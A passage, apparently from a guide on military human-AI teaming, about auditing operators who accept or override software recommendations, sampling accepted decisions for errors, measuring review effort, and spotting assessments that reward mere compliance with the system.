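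Operators can abuse this protection by giving the same reason, "insufficient confidence in track", for every refusal, and managers can abuse it by calling any override they dislike unreasonable. Asking operators for one specific piece of evidence deals with most of the first problem, and using reviewers from another unit deals with the second. The protection should shield operators from punishment but leave their assessment scores unchanged. An operator who rejects 40 of 90 correct recommendations in good faith should not be reprimanded, but she needs more training before she supervises a missile battery.

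Most organisations examine overrides because they cause arguments. Suppose a unit accepts 10,000 recommendations in a month and 1% of them are wrong. A review of the overrides would find none of those 100 errors, whereas a random sample of 300 acceptances would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contained three, it would show that errors are getting through, but the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 0.3% to 2.9%, which is too wide to compare individuals.

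The sample has to be random, because a manager who picks the files will pick tidy ones. Reviewers should not see the first operator's decision until they have made their own. They also need evidence that did not come from the same software. If the reviewer of the Chinese ship report had asked another chatbot to read the same intercepts, it might have repeated the mistake. Each report should therefore link to the original manifest and intercepts, and record which model handled them.

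Time to check recommendations is the hardest safeguard to keep because it requires more staff. Once a unit knows how long each check takes, it can work out how many reviewers it needs at its busiest hour. Some decisions will still leave no time for a check. For those, the commander should decide and state in advance how far to trust the software, so that the operator can be blamed for less.

Average review times can hide cursory reviews. If reviewers spend ten seconds on each of 90 files and 15 minutes on each of ten others, the average is 99 seconds, although they barely looked at 90 of the 100 files. A minimum time doesn't solve this, because a reviewer can open a file, wait two minutes without reading it and then approve it. A minimum would also delay obvious cases. It is more useful to record which evidence reviewers opened and, in a few randomly chosen cases, to ask them what it showed.

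### Signs that an assessment has become a compliance test

Most of these signs appear in ordinary paperwork, and an outsider could look for them in an afternoon. Any one of them may have an innocent explanation.

- The report gives one score, such as agreement with the system or overall accuracy.
- The software was right throughout the session, or wrong only in ways that the course had rehearsed.
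- An operator has to justify an override in writing but can accept with a click.
- Wrong overrides lead to retraining, while missed errors lead to a note about the software.
- Almost everyone passes, and the pass rate rises just before readiness reports are due.
- The results go first to the manager responsible for getting people to use the system.
- Somebody removed or rewrote an event after crews did badly on it.
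- Scores improve while the share of decisions with any recorded check falls.
- Overrides drop sharply after the employer sets a target for AI use, although the software has not changed.

After a scandal, an organisation may instead encourage too many overrides. The signs are that it praises overrides as proof of independence, operators refuse good advice to look careful, and debriefs leave out the harm those refusals caused.

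The unit can check its scoring by running two imaginary candidates through it, one who accepts every recommendation and one who rejects them all. In the 120-track air-defence session described earlier, the first would get 110 tracks right, or 92%, without opening a readout. The second would reject all seven wrong labels, but also all 110 correct recommendations. If either passes, the unit should change the scoring before it tests real operators.
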